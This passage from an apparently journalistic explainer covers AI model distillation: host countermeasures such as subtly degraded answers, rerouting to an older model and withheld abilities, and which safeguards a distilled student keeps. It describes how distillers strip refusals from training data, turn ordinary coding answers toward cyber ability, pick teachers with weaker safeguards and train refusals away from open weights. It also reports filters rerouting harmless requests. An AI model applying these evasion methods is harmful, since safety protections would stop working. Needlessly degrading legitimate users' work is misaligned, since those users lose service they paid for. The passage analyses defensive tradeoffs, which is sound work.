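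The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that they teach less. In the earlier example, replacing "flu" with "measles" would train the student towards the wrong diagnosis. But if the suspicion is mistaken, the person reading the answer may be a doctor. Unlike a user who is refused, one who gets a subtly worse answer has no reason to look for another. The agencies also say that Chinese companies test answers for signs of such countermeasures, so distillers may discard altered answers that an ordinary user would trust. This makes the defence hard to justify unless the host is almost certain that the user is a distiller. Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make answers less useful for distillation without harming legitimate customers, but gave no results.

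Suspected distillation also triggers Fable 5's fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, which is a milder response. TechSpot reports that Diane Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, acknowledged that Fable's filters would reroute some harmless requests. Paying customers would then get an older model's work on a task that may have needed the newer one.

Rerouting protects only the difference in ability between the two models. Opus's answers are also valuable for training other models, and most of the campaigns Anthropic described in September targeted Opus models, including 4.8. A company could go further and offer its best model only inside its own products. Lambert doubts that any leading company will, because selling direct access to other developers is too important to its business.

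### What the student inherits

An ability that the host never shows users is safer from distillation than from theft, because the model's answers contain no examples of it to train on, while stolen weights include it.

| Restriction on the teacher | Someone copies the weights | Someone distils the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, identity checks and logs | Lost | Lost |
| Trained refusals | Kept until someone trains them away | Passed on only if the examples include them |
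| An ability the host always blocks | Available | No examples to learn from |
| An ability the teacher lacks | Absent | Absent unless the student learns it elsewhere |

Some evidence supports the third row. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted users could access. Z.ai tried to obtain Fable's cybersecurity skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. A host can withhold an ability from distillers only as long as the ability isn't available with fewer restrictions from a comparable model.

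General skill is much harder to withhold because customers pay for it. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can bring a student model closer to dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects. For example, ordinary programming answers teach much of the skill needed to find security flaws, and the student's developer can then fine-tune the model on the specialized part. A filter that blocks only forbidden subjects would let all the programming answers through.

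The student need not inherit the teacher's refusals either. It learns to refuse from examples of refusals, and a distiller who wants useful answers has good reason to leave those out. In April 2026, Kratsios warned in a memo that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately strip out security protections, as ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports. Often a company would have nothing to strip out, because the teacher's answers contain no refusals if none of the requests touched on a forbidden subject. The student's developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but if the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can train those refusals away.
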